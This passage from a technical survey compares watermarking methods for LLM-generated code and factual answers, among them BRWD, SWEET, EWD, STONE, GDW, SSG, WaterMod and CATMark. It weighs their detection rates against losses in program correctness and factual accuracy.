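Some low-entropy tokens are very informative, even though giving them little weight makes sense on average. For example, when the model gives a red token a probability of 0.99, a green token would rarely appear instead without a watermark, and a delta of 2 makes this about seven times as likely. SWEET's detector gives that green token no weight, and EWD gives it almost none. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* that this wastes some of the best evidence.

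Their detector, BRWD, asks how much more likely each token is with the watermark than without it. If P_G is the total probability of the green tokens before the bias, the token's score is

$$\delta \cdot [\text{green}] - \ln\!\big(e^{\delta}P_G + 1 - P_G\big)$$

where [green] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The detector adds up the scores. With a delta of 2, the unexpected green token in the example scores 1.94, whereas a green token at an even choice between green and red scores 0.57. If the model writes the expected red token, the score is −0.06. An expected green token scores only 0.01, because it would have appeared anyway.

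Huang and colleagues prove that no other test catches more marked text at the same false-positive rate, if unmarked text follows the model's own probabilities. Human writing only approximates those probabilities. A programmer with an unusual style often writes tokens to which the model gave low probability. By chance, about a quarter of these tokens will be green where the model favored red, and about a quarter will be red where it favored green. Each such token moves the score up or down by almost 2, so scores for unusual human code will vary widely. The deployer should therefore set the detection threshold on varied human code, including code that is improbable under the model.

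The table shows the detection rates that Huang and colleagues measured at a 1% false-positive rate for text with an ordinary green-list watermark. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector that has the original prompt, and the second is for one that uses a generic prompt. StarCoder2-7B generated the programs, and DeepSeekMath-7B generated the mathematics.

| Benchmark | Plain count | EWD | BRWD |
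|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 10.9 / 9.7 | 44.5 / 24.6 | 63.9 / 29.8 |
| MBPP | 8.0 / 8.0 | 35.1 / 17.1 | 43.6 / 28.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 8.0 / 7.1 | 52.6 / 11.6 | 91.0 / 27.3 |

With the original prompt, BRWD is clearly better on every benchmark. Some of its extra signal comes from unexpected green tokens at nearly forced positions, which are often errors that the watermark caused. SWEET doesn't bias those positions, so its text lacks that evidence. BRWD still raised detection of SWEET's HumanEval programs from 32.2% with SWEET's own detector to 58.7%, and this improvement must come from positions above the entropy threshold. Even a high-entropy position may be uninformative, because the likely tokens may all happen to be green, and BRWD takes that into account.

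### Detecting without the model or the prompt

Anyone with the secret key can count the green tokens in text watermarked with a plain green list. SWEET, EWD and BRWD also need the model's probabilities at every position, so the detector has to run a language model over the text. This adds little computing time: Lu and colleagues measured 0.083 seconds per 200-token text for EWD and 0.039 for the plain count, compared with 9.5 seconds to generate the text. Access is a bigger problem, because a company that keeps its model private can't give a school or a court the detector without also giving them the model.

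A smaller model can sometimes replace the original during detection. *Who Wrote this Code?* watermarked text from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and detected the watermark using the 7-billion-parameter version, with little loss in detection performance. The paper notes that both models had the same training data, which probably made their uncertainty similar. An unrelated model may be a worse substitute.

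The missing prompt is often the harder problem. If the prompt asks for a function that takes a list called `prices`, that name is highly predictable when the model writes the loop. A detector that sees only the code may estimate high entropy there. Such errors make it count tokens that were never watermarked and skip some that were. For SWEET and EWD, this mainly causes missed detections. It adds few false alarms, because the colours of human-written tokens are unrelated to the entropy estimate.

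In the table, EWD's detection rate on mathematics fell from 52.6% to 11.6% without the original prompt, which left it little better than a plain count. Lu and colleagues found a similar drop on MBPP when they replaced the prompt with a generic instruction to write a solution. A teacher checking coursework will usually know the question, though not everything a student typed around it, but someone who finds a suspicious file in a public code repository will rarely have any of the prompt. Detection rates measured with the original prompt are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work on code found online.

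Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, removed the need for the original model by training a small predictor. Their system converts the preceding tokens back to ordinary text and feeds it to a small embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then predicts whether the entropy of the next token is above or below a threshold. The two models together have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's 15.5 billion. The generator and the detector use the same predictor, so they can select the same positions even when a prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction can still damage the output by biasing a forced token.

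The table gives their results with StarCoder. Each cell shows pass@1, followed by the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 5%.

| Method | Detector's model size | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | none | 33.4 | 37.8 |
| Plain green list | none | 25.3 / 65.2% | 24.2 / 71.8% |
| SWEET | 15.5 billion | 30.1 / 78.9% | 32.2 / 53.6% |
| SWEET with a smaller model | 1 billion | 25.3 / 61.5% | 29.3 / 48.7% |
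| Invisible Entropy | 130 million | 29.4 / 78.7% | 30.1 / 53.4% |

Invisible Entropy comes close to SWEET with the full model, but it still loses 12% of the solved problems on HumanEval and 20% on MBPP. The comparison somewhat favours Invisible Entropy, because Gu, Wang and colleagues averaged SWEET's results over several thresholds but reported their own method at the best setting that kept the loss of pass@1 within 20%.

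The predictor is right about 81% to 87% of the time on MBPP, the benchmark that supplied its training problems, and 67% to 76% of the time on HumanEval. Replacing its predictions with random values made the watermark clearly worse, so it had learned something useful. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of this, because most positions in code have low entropy and always predicting low entropy might also score well. The predictor's accuracy on other programming languages is unknown. It was also trained on prompts followed by code, so a missing prompt is probably still a problem.

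The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in parameters. Detection on all of HumanEval took 100 seconds, compared with 111 for SWEET and 56 for the plain green list. The main benefit is that a company can give the detector to others without exposing its model.

Invisible Entropy also chooses the threshold separately for each answer. It starts at 1.5 and goes down in steps of 0.3, comparing the number of green tokens and the marked share of the text at neighbouring thresholds. It stops when the higher threshold gives more green tokens from a smaller marked share, and uses that higher threshold. Raising the threshold on a fixed text could never increase the number of green tokens, so the search has to generate the answer again at each threshold. In the worst case it generates five versions of one answer, which would take a lot of computation in a service with many users.

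### Thresholds for mixed output

A coding assistant's response usually combines a program with an explanation, comments and perhaps a table of results, and entropy differs greatly between these parts. If the entropy threshold is low enough to mark many tokens in a short explanation, the watermark also biases many tokens in the code. Raising the threshold to protect the code may leave too few marked tokens in the prose for reliable detection.

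Zhang and colleagues designed CATMark to set the threshold by context. At each step, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with the average pattern of several categories that it builds up as it writes. It assigns the position to the closest category, or starts a new one if none is close enough. In practice, some categories contain mostly code and others mostly comments. Each category keeps a record of its past entropies, and CATMark sets the threshold at a quantile of that record, given by

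$$q = e^{-\bar H}$$

where H̄ is the category's average entropy. If the average is 0.1, as it might be for code, q is 0.90 and the watermark acts on roughly the most uncertain tenth of positions. If the average is 1, as it might be for comments, q is 0.37 and it acts on nearly two-thirds. The rule has a weak spot at the start of each category. In the main tests, CATMark applied the bias to the first five positions of every new category whatever their entropy, because it had no history to go by. Some of these positions could be forced tokens.

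Zhang and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one of them specialised in code. All methods used a delta of 2 and put half the vocabulary on the green list. Each cell shows the share of problems solved, followed by the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 5%.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 74.4 / 21.3% | 50.5 / 10.4% | 68.6 / 55.0% |
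| EWD | 74.6 / 81.7% | 50.5 / 64.4% | 68.6 / 99.0% |
| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1 / 67.7% | 50.9 / 65.8% | 70.0 / 96.6% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3 / 43.9% | 51.5 / 33.4% | 69.4 / 79.8% |
| CATMark | 82.3 / 82.9% | 51.6 / 67.2% | 71.6 / 99.0% |

In the two SWEET rows, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.2 increased pass@1 on HumanEval by about a point, or two problems, and cut detection by a third. CATMark matched the higher pass@1 with much better detection. Part of that improvement comes from its detector, which weights tokens by entropy as EWD does. EWD alone raised detection on HumanEval from 21.3% to 81.7% without changing the watermark. A fairer test of CATMark's context-dependent threshold would compare it with SWEET's generation paired with EWD's detector.

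The main comparison has no unmarked baseline, so it doesn't show how much CATMark reduces capability. In a side experiment that gives a rough idea, Zhang and colleagues tried a different formula for the quantile, which marked so little text that the detector did no better than chance. That nearly unmarked model scored 81.4 on HumanEval and 51.8 on MBPP, and the standard formula in the same experiment scored 82.9 and 50.7. The loss therefore seems small, but differences of one or two problems on HumanEval are well within the noise.

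They also had a language model grade answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, from 0 to 3. CATMark averaged 2.72, and all the other methods scored between 2.28 and 2.32. Watermark damage probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because raising SWEET's threshold from 0.6 to 1.2 marks fewer tokens but hardly changed the grade. Without a score for unmarked text, the result is weak evidence that CATMark preserves quality.

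The detector has no record of which category each position belonged to during generation, so it computes a single threshold for the whole text and uses entropy weights to limit the mismatch. In an answer that is mostly prose, that threshold could exclude some of the marked positions in the code. The watermark may therefore be detectable in the whole answer but not in code copied out of it.

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Watermark*, trained a small neural network to decide where to apply the bias. The network takes the entropy at the current position, an embedding of the preceding text and the share of tokens marked so far, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The system applies the watermark if that number exceeds a threshold, which is lower when only a small share of the text has been marked. Training rewards the network for a high z and for keeping the meaning close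 to that of the unmarked text, using a method that looks for changes to the network that improve both.

Wang, Shu and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 news texts and tested it on 500 others. With OPT-6.7B, text from the plain green list had a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 17.9 for SWEET and 13.6 for the learned selector. All three had detection rates of at least 99.8% at a 2% false-positive rate, too close to perfect to show whether one watermark was weaker than another. After a paraphrasing attack, the detector identified 92.4% of SWEET's texts and 85.2% of the learned selector's, at a 10% false-positive rate. Part of the selector's gain in perplexity may therefore come from a weaker watermark. With GPT-J-6B, the selector again had lower perplexity than SWEET (11.7 against 15.2), and detection after paraphrasing was almost equal.

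The selector network learned to avoid prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation and symbols, and to prefer adjectives and adverbs. Avoiding punctuation and symbols would probably help in code, where they carry much of the syntax. But the main tests used only news text and a single watermark key, and they measured quality by perplexity and similarity of meaning, neither of which shows whether a program runs. To use the selector for code, a deployer would need to retrain it on programs and measure pass@1 under several keys.

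## Protecting syntax in watermarked code

Entropy gating applies the watermark only where the model is uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that those positions are safe to mark. Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, grouped the tokens of Python programs by role and found that keywords such as `if`, `return` and `not` had the highest average entropy of any class. An entropy threshold therefore lets the watermark affect tokens that determine what the program does. To avoid this, some newer watermarks skip syntax tokens, while others change how the vocabulary is split so that a good token is always green.

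### Entropy by token class

Kim and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on MBPP+ and on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, and computed the entropy at every step. They averaged it separately for five syntax classes (keywords, whitespace, types, operators, and delimiters such as brackets and commas) and for the remaining tokens, mostly names and literal values. Entropy was fairly high for the remaining tokens and one syntax class, and lower for the other four syntax classes.

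The result for keywords makes sense because a model may give `if`, `for` and `return` similar probabilities at the start of a line, and each leads to a different program. Choosing `False` instead of `True` leaves code that still runs but does the wrong thing.

Few keywords get marked, though, despite their high average entropy. With a threshold of 0.9, SWEET selected 29% of the tokens on HumanEval+, and 12.6% of those were syntax. Fewer than a tenth of these syntax tokens were keywords, and most were delimiters and whitespace. A solution of average length (188 tokens) would therefore have about 55 marked tokens, including seven syntax tokens and, on average, less than one keyword. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, also found that names and values have higher average entropy than syntax tokens taken together. This is compatible with the high average for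 keywords, because keywords are a small part of the syntax.

### STONE

The watermark that Kim and colleagues built on this finding, STONE, works as follows at each step:

1. The program draws a trial token from the model's unchanged probabilities.
2. If the trial token is on a list of syntax tokens for the language, the program leaves the probabilities alone.
3. Otherwise it adds delta to the logits of the green tokens.
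4. It discards the trial token and draws the one it will write.

The detector skips every syntax token and counts the green tokens among the rest. It needs the key, the tokeniser and the syntax list, but no language model. On HumanEval+ it took 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 for SWEET's detector.

This protects forced syntax almost completely. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.99, the trial token is something else at most 1% of the time, so the bias rarely applies. Forced names get no protection. If the only correct variable name has a probability of 0.99, the trial token is nearly always that name, and the bias applies as it would with an ordinary green list. SWEET would exempt that position. Keywords aren't fully exempt from the bias. Where a keyword and a name are equally likely, the trial token is a name half the time, and the bias then boosts green keywords too.

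Kim and colleagues tested STONE with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at a temperature of 1. Delta was 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 elsewhere, and half the vocabulary was green. Each cell shows pass@1 as a percentage, then AUROC.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Plain green list | Plain list, EWD detector | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 57.1 | 49.9 / 0.831 | 49.9 / 0.965 | 50.2 / 0.867 | 57.1 / 0.982 |
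| HumanEval+ (Python) | 59.5 | 57.3 / 0.523 | 57.3 / 0.730 | 57.4 / 0.710 | 58.7 / 0.777 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | – | 57.6 / 0.621 | 57.6 / 0.681 | 58.4 / 0.641 | 62.2 / 0.729 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | – | 38.7 / 0.546 | 38.7 / 0.646 | 41.3 / 0.580 | 44.5 / 0.721 |

The MBPP+ row is the best evidence for leaving syntax unmarked. SWEET marks names, values and syntax where the model is uncertain, while STONE marks names and values whether or not the model is certain. STONE solved about 28 more problems, so marking uncertain syntax probably caused SWEET's lower score, although the comparison doesn't separate keywords from brackets or whitespace. On HumanEval+ the gap is about two problems, which could easily be chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, STONE again had the highest pass@1 on both Python benchmarks, but the EWD detector had a slightly higher AUROC on HumanEval+ (0.755 against 0.741).

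The AUROC of 0.982 on MBPP+ seems too high for short functions. The reference solutions average 40 tokens. A delta of 1 can raise the share of green tokens to 73% at most, and even at that share, an AUROC of 0.982 requires about 37 non-syntax tokens, all at positions where the model has no preference among the candidates. Generation took about 8 seconds per problem on both MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which suggests that the model's answers on MBPP+ were much longer than the reference solutions. The AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the watermark can be detected in a 40-token function.

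### Two scores that combine quality and detection

Kim and colleagues also proposed a single score for code watermarks, STEM:

$$\text{STEM} = \alpha\,\text{pass@1} + \beta\,\text{AUROC} + \zeta\left(1 - \frac{|\text{PPL}_{wm} - \text{PPL}|}{\text{PPL}}\right)$$

PPL is the perplexity of the unmarked code, and PPL_wm is the perplexity of the marked code. The three weights add up to 1, and each is one third in the main results.

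With these equal weights, unwatermarked code scores well on STEM. On HumanEval+, it has a pass@1 of 0.595, an AUROC of 0.5 and no change in perplexity, for a STEM of 0.698, compared with 0.694 for the plain green list and 0.781 for STONE. Detection no better than chance still gets half the maximum detection score, and the perplexity term was above 0.97 for every method on that benchmark, so it separates them very little. The weights also let an AUROC gain of 0.10 cancel a 10-point loss in pass@1, which few users of a coding assistant would accept.

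Kim and colleagues tried 66 combinations of weights, and STONE came first in at least 90% of them on every benchmark. But with Qwen it had the highest pass@1 and AUROC on all four benchmarks, so almost any weights would have put it first. Delta was the same in every combination.

Yu and colleagues varied delta from just above 0 to 5 for each of several green-list methods. They plotted detection F1, which combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are really marked, against pass@1. Their score, AUTC, is the average F1 over the range of pass@1 that all the methods reached. STONE did badly, scoring 0.666 on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and random sampling, against 0.745 for the plain green list and 0.784 for SWEET. Yu and colleagues suggest that STONE leaves too few tokens to mark. They also used a temperature of 0.1, which leaves much less choice at each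 token than the temperature of 1 that Kim and colleagues used.

AUTC has weaknesses too. In that comparison, pass@1 ranged from 7.9% to 39.0%, so much of the average comes from watermarks that broke most of the programs. The F1 values are also odd. At the 1% false-positive rate that Yu and colleagues give, a very weak watermark should have an F1 near zero, yet no method scored below 0.666 in any of their tests. That is almost exactly the F1 of a detector that flags everything in an even mix of marked and unmarked code. Their thresholds may have allowed a false-positive rate far above 1%, in which case STONE's detector, with its F1 of 0.666, was useless in that test.

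Their own method, the Grammar-Driven Watermark (GDW), scored highest in every test, with 0.811 in the comparison above. An incremental parser finds which tokens the grammar allows next, and GDW biases only the green tokens among those. Names and values get twice the bias of syntax tokens, and twice the weight in detection. With StarCoder2-3B, removing the grammar check lowered AUTC from 0.860 to 0.817. Generation took 14% longer with GDW, mainly because of the parser, compared with 5% longer with STONE. The grammar check can't protect a variable name when only one name is correct, because a wrong name is still grammatical, and GDW applies its stronger bias to names. Under beam search, the plain green list came close to GDW (0.832 against 0.847), so some deployers could get most of the benefit by switching to beam search.

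*SynMark* (2026) instead limits the size of the watermark's bias. When the cap is active, no boosted token can overtake the model's first choice. If a boosted token was already close to the first choice, *SynMark* keeps the full bias to preserve the watermark signal. The cap therefore protects a clear first choice under greedy decoding, but not under random sampling.

### Learning which parts can change

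A parser can also show which parts of a program could be written differently. It turns the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which a loop, for example, is a node with its condition and body as branches. Guo and Cheng (2025), in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, used such trees to train a watermark named ACW (AST-guided Code Watermarking). ACW learns to bias the model's token choices in the parts that the trees identify as replaceable. It also assigns tokens to the green and red lists according to the meaning of the context instead of at random.

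Guo and Cheng report a significant improvement in detection accuracy over existing methods, with negligible impact on whether the code works. The example commands in the code that TimeLovercc published as *Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* cover Python problems from MBPP and a C++ version of HumanEval. A tree has limits as a guide to safe swaps. Exchanging `a` and `b` in `a + b` changes nothing if they are numbers, but it changes the result if they are strings, and the tree alone often doesn't show which they are. (An unrelated method, *ACW* (2024), rewrites finished code with transformations that preserve its behaviour, so results for the two shouldn't be mixed up.)

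*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeTracer, a related system that trains a separate watermark model. The model reads a short window of preceding tokens, decides whether to mark the next position and chooses the green list for it. Training rewards the model for green tokens and a high z-score, and adds a reward of 1 only if the program passes all its tests. This comes closer to what users care about than any rule based on token classes, though only for programs like those in training.

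The detector needs only the watermark model, not the language model or the prompt. But its z-test assumes that tokens in unmarked code fall on the green list at a fixed rate, equal to the list's share of the vocabulary. This is roughly true for a random list, but if a learned list favours sensible tokens, ordinary human code may contain green tokens far more often, so the deployer has to calibrate the detection threshold on human code.

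### Splitting the vocabulary by rank

WaterMod and SSG mark every kind of token but sort the vocabulary by probability before splitting it. WaterMod, the method of Park and colleagues, numbers the tokens from 0 and puts the even ranks in one list and the odd ranks in the other. The key and the entropy then decide which list is green. The odd list, which lacks the model's first choice, is green with probability

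$$p_{\text{odd}} = \left(\frac{H}{\log_2 V}\right)^{1.2}$$

where H is the entropy and V is the size of the vocabulary. SSG, the method of Gu and colleagues, pairs neighbouring ranks and tosses a separate, fair coin for each pair.

Suppose a function has reached `return`, and the model gives `total` a probability of 0.70, `result` 0.20, `sum` 0.06 and `None` 0.04. Only `total` is right. With a delta of 2:

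- **Random split.** Each token is green or red independently. If `total` and `sum` are green, the probability of `total` rises to 0.88. If only `result` is green, it falls to 0.31. In one case out of eight all four have the same colour and nothing changes.
- **WaterMod.** The lists are `total` with `sum`, and `result` with `None`. The entropy is 1.25 bits, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the list without `total` is green only 4% of the time. `total` then falls to 0.28, and otherwise it rises to 0.88.
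- **SSG.** Either `total` or `result` is green, with equal chances. `total` rises to 0.88 or 0.90 in the first case and falls to 0.26 or 0.28 in the second.

The table averages over all the splits.

| Split | Average probability of `total` | Written token is green, no watermark | Written token is green, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 50% | 73% |
| WaterMod | 0.86 | 74% | 95% |
| SSG | 0.58 | 50% | 83% |

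SSG gives the strongest signal and does slightly more damage than a random split. WaterMod makes the right token more likely than it was without a watermark, because its green tokens are roughly the ones the model would have written anyway. Unmarked output from the same model is therefore also mostly green, as is any human code to which the model assigns high probability.

Park and colleagues tested WaterMod on Qwen-2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding and a delta of 1. On MBPP+, it had a pass@1 of 36.8% and an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 29.9% and 0.724 for the plain green list. On GSM8K, accuracy was 53.8% and detection was perfect. They don't report scores without a watermark, so we don't know how much the watermark lowers them. A rival watermark that groups tokens of similar meaning solved 41.3% of the MBPP+ problems, but its detector was useless. The model may therefore well score above 36.8%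 without a watermark.

Under greedy decoding, the model would choose `total` in the `return` example with or without the watermark, because its lead over `result` (1.25 in logits) exceeds delta. The detector would still usually count it as green. Park and colleagues compared marked text only with human text, so their perfect detection could largely reflect how predictable the text is to the model. Their paraphrasing test also suggests this, because the average z was still 9.95 after ChatGPT reworded the GSM8K solutions without access to the key. Park and colleagues attribute the high score to tokens that ChatGPT can't change because of the mathematics. Testing unmarked solutions from the same model would help to show how much of the detection depends on the watermark.

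A version of WaterMod that hides a 16-bit message shows how much it helps to keep the model's top token green. It splits the ranks into four lists, and the message determines which one is green, so the top token is usually red. With a delta of 2.5, pass@1 on MBPP+ was 26.2%, more than 10 points lower than before, though the larger delta accounts for part of the drop.

SSG leaves the model's first choice equally likely to be green or red, and its signal doesn't depend on that choice being green. Gu and colleagues prove that if the top token has probability p₁, the green list always holds between (1 − p₁)/2 and (1 + p₁)/2 of the total probability. When p₁ is 0.70, the lower limit is 0.15, which is a useful guarantee. When p₁ is 0.99, the limit falls to 0.005, so very little signal remains at forced positions. Balancing only the top two tokens gave most of the benefit without sorting the whole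 vocabulary.

SSG's gains vary widely. For LLaMA-3-8B with a plain count of green tokens, SSG raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 21.1% to 85.5% on MBPP, but only from 13.4% to 14.0% on HumanEval. With the EWD detector, the HumanEval rate rose from 26.8% to 59.1%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the original prompts with a generic one, SSG sometimes made detection worse. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval with EWD, it lowered the rate from 43.3% to 28.0%.

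The harm from a bias depends on which tokens get it, as the `return` example shows. Gu and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that SSG preserves quality because it adds the same total bias to the vocabulary as a random split. Their pass@1 scores are too noisy to show whether it does. For LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval, the plain green list scored 27.4% with the ordinary detector and 34.1% with EWD, although the detector can't affect the programs.

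### The signal in a 50-token function

Suppose a function has 50 tokens, half of them syntax. The model is certain about 38 of them. At each of the other 12, three of which are syntax, it gives two tokens equal probability. The last column gives the expected z at a delta of 2, except for GDW, which uses a delta of 2 on names and values and 1 on syntax.

| Method | The detector needs | Languages tested | Expected z |
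|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | key | Python, C++, Java, Go | 0.6 |
| STONE | key, syntax list | Python, C++, Java | 0.7 |
| GDW | key, syntax list | Python, Java, Go | 0.7 |
| SWEET | key, model, ideally the prompt | Python, C++, Java, Go | 1.3 |
| SSG with EWD | key, model, ideally the prompt | Python | 2.6 |

STONE barely improves on the plain list because most of the names it counts are forced. Even if all 25 non-syntax tokens were completely open, its expected z would be only 3.8. SSG does best because the two likely tokens always have opposite colours. To keep false positives below 1%, its detector would have to require at least 11 green tokens of the 12, and it would then detect about 57% of marked functions. That is too few to judge a single function reliably, and this rate assumes that the detector has the prompt.

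WaterMod is missing from the table because its z-test doesn't work on this kind of text. The 38 certain tokens are almost always green, so the expected z is 6.7 with the watermark and 5.4 without it, and a threshold of 4 would flag the text either way.

Published results can't replace this kind of calculation because the experiments differ too much. Kim and colleagues used deltas of 0.5 and 1 at a temperature of 1, Park and colleagues used greedy decoding on a much smaller model, and Gu and colleagues used a delta of 2. Baselines differ even for the same model. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without a watermark solved 59.5% of HumanEval+, while Gu and colleagues found that it solved 31.8% of HumanEval, which has easier tests.

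Tests of CodeIP, a watermark that uses a trained predictor of the next token's type, also disagree. Kim and colleagues ran the original implementation with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and got a pass@1 of 1.8% on HumanEval+ and zero on C++. Yu and colleagues rebuilt part of CodeIP because its training code wasn't public. In their tests with the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model, CodeIP ranked second, behind GDW, on HumanEval under random sampling.

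## Preserving exact facts and quotations

A wrong date or dosage fits a sentence as well as the right one, so grammar doesn't prevent these errors. Entropy gating isn't reliable either, since the model's entropy may be high at a number even when the prompt contains it. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* measures the problem in the most detail, testing six watermarks on questions whose answers are in the prompt.

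### Answering from a supplied passage

Many systems look up a document and give it to the model along with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. To imitate this, the researchers used Wikipedia passages that each contained at least three facts of the same type. They prepared 250 questions for each of four types of fact: numbers, dates and times, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". For each question, they compared a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one. An answer failed if it omitted a required fact, changed a value or contradicted the passage. They graded most answers by matching them against the passage, allowing harmless differences such as another date format.

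Their measure is the net factual loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{fact}} = \frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}} - N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N}$$

With TextSeal, 77 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 38 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points.

The researchers set the strength of each watermark so that its detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of marked answers at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the net factual loss for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show the loss with the repairs described below.

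| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection | 90%, token repair | 90%, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| SWEET | 2.3% | 15.0% | 23.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| DiPmark | 0.7% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Gumbel sampling | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

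DiPmark is a distribution-preserving watermark, and GumbelSoft is a variant of Gumbel sampling that gives more varied answers. Results were similar for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. At 90% detection, the plain green list lost 14.4% on Mistral and 13.7% on Qwen, while the SynthID-style scheme lost 2.9% and 2.4%. The green list damaged numbers and dates most.

SWEET did worse than the plain green list, even though it does not watermark low-entropy positions. Its entropy threshold was 0.695, and many factual tokens were above it.

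The green-list losses come from a very strong watermark. Unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, which left little uncertainty for a watermark to use. Reaching 90% detection raised perplexity to 12.98, and one printed answer contains "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange". A weaker watermark, with 50% detection, had a perplexity of 3.01 and a loss of only 2.1%. A deployer who needs reliable detection in short factual answers should expect losses like those at 90% detection.

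### How an altered word can lead to a wrong fact

A watermark can cause a factual error in two ways. It can favour a wrong token at the moment when the model writes the fact, or it can change an earlier word and so alter the model's later predictions. If z is a token's score without a watermark and b is what the watermark adds at the current step, the total change in the score is

$$b(y) + \big[z(y \mid \text{marked text so far}) - z(y \mid \text{unmarked text so far})\big].$$

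Suppose the passage gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark might first make the model write "session" instead of "meeting". The synonym is harmless, but it could slightly lower the model's probability for "12". A bias toward "21" may then be enough to produce the wrong date.

The researchers looked for this second effect in the model's attention, the weights it gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They watermarked the ordinary words in an answer but not the factual tokens, then measured how much attention the model gave to the supporting facts in the passage. This attention fell as the watermark in the preceding words became easier to detect.

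In one experiment, the same question appeared first, second or third in a set of three. Under watermarking, attention to the relevant facts was lower when the question came later. Without a watermark, position made much less difference. In a test with a green-list watermark, removing the bias from factual tokens prevented some errors, but others remained and became more common further into the answer. After about 70 tokens, the remaining errors outnumbered the prevented ones.

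A model that pays less attention to a fact may still use it just as much. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* gives more direct evidence that an answer's opening words affect what follows, though from only three medical questions. It tested how the model continued answers that began with different phrases. With a watermark, the model more often followed a misleading opening that it would otherwise have dismissed, and accuracy fell by 14 to 25 points.

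### Two repairs for factual errors

The first repair in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* removes the watermark's bias from tokens that belong to facts in the passage. A named-entity recogniser, which picks out names and similar items, and a set of pattern rules identify these facts. The second repair increases the attention scores of the same facts inside the model, to make up for attention lost because the watermark changed earlier words. The increase depends on how strong the watermark is in the text so far and on the current position in the answer.

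The first repair reduced the green-list loss from 12.9% to 2.4%, and adding the second reduced it to 0.9%. The researchers retuned the watermark after each repair to keep detection at 90%, so the gain doesn't come from weakening it. Generation slowed only from 1.48 to 1.46 tokens per second. Two general methods for reducing factual errors helped less. DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers of the model, left a loss of 9.6%. DeCoRe, which weakens the parts of the model that retrieve information and contrasts the result with the normal prediction, left a loss of 3.2% and slowed generation by about a quarter.

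The first repair needs control over token scores, and the second also needs access to the model's attention calculations and separate data for calibration. A company that runs its own model can provide this, but API customers usually can't. Both repairs extract the facts from a passage, so they can't protect facts the model recalls from training. Even with both repairs, the green-list loss was 6.3% at 98% detection.

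The formula for the first repair removes the bias only from tokens that occur in the passage's facts, so a wrong token that doesn't occur there can still get a boost. If none of the rivals is in the passage, the right token is in effect always red. In the earlier example, with the right token at 0.99 and a delta of 2, its probability would always be 0.959, below the ordinary green list's average of 0.977. The repair can therefore help only where the main rivals are also in the passage, or if the program actually turns the watermark off for the whole position, which is what a deployer should do.

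Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Corrupt the Fact*, always put the tokens of names and other entities from the source on the green list. In the same example, this would raise the right token's probability to 0.994. Their system writes an unmarked answer, then rewrites it with a watermark and instructions to keep the facts. On 50 questions, it reduced the share of altered or missing facts from 14.67% to 5.56%. But detection AUC fell from 98.6% to 90.7%, because unmarked answers that use the source's facts also contain many green tokens.

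### Why distribution-preserving watermarks lost accuracy

Gumbel sampling and the SynthID-style scheme should not reduce average accuracy if they preserve the model's distribution. In theory, changes to earlier words can't reduce accuracy either, because every possible opening of the text keeps its original probability. The losses of 2.7% and 3.7% therefore need another explanation.

An unlucky key is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses. It could contribute, because the guarantee applies only to the average over keys, and the number of keys used in the factual tests is not reported. But a thousand varied questions average out much of the luck in a single key. The three models also split text into tokens differently, so the same key should affect them differently, yet all three lost similar amounts, between 2.4% and 2.9% with the SynthID-style scheme and between 3.6% and 4.1% with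 Gumbel sampling.

Using many keys makes false positives more likely, because the detector has to try each key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the effect. By that formula, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of texts per key would wrongly flag 63% with 100 keys, unless it used a stricter threshold.

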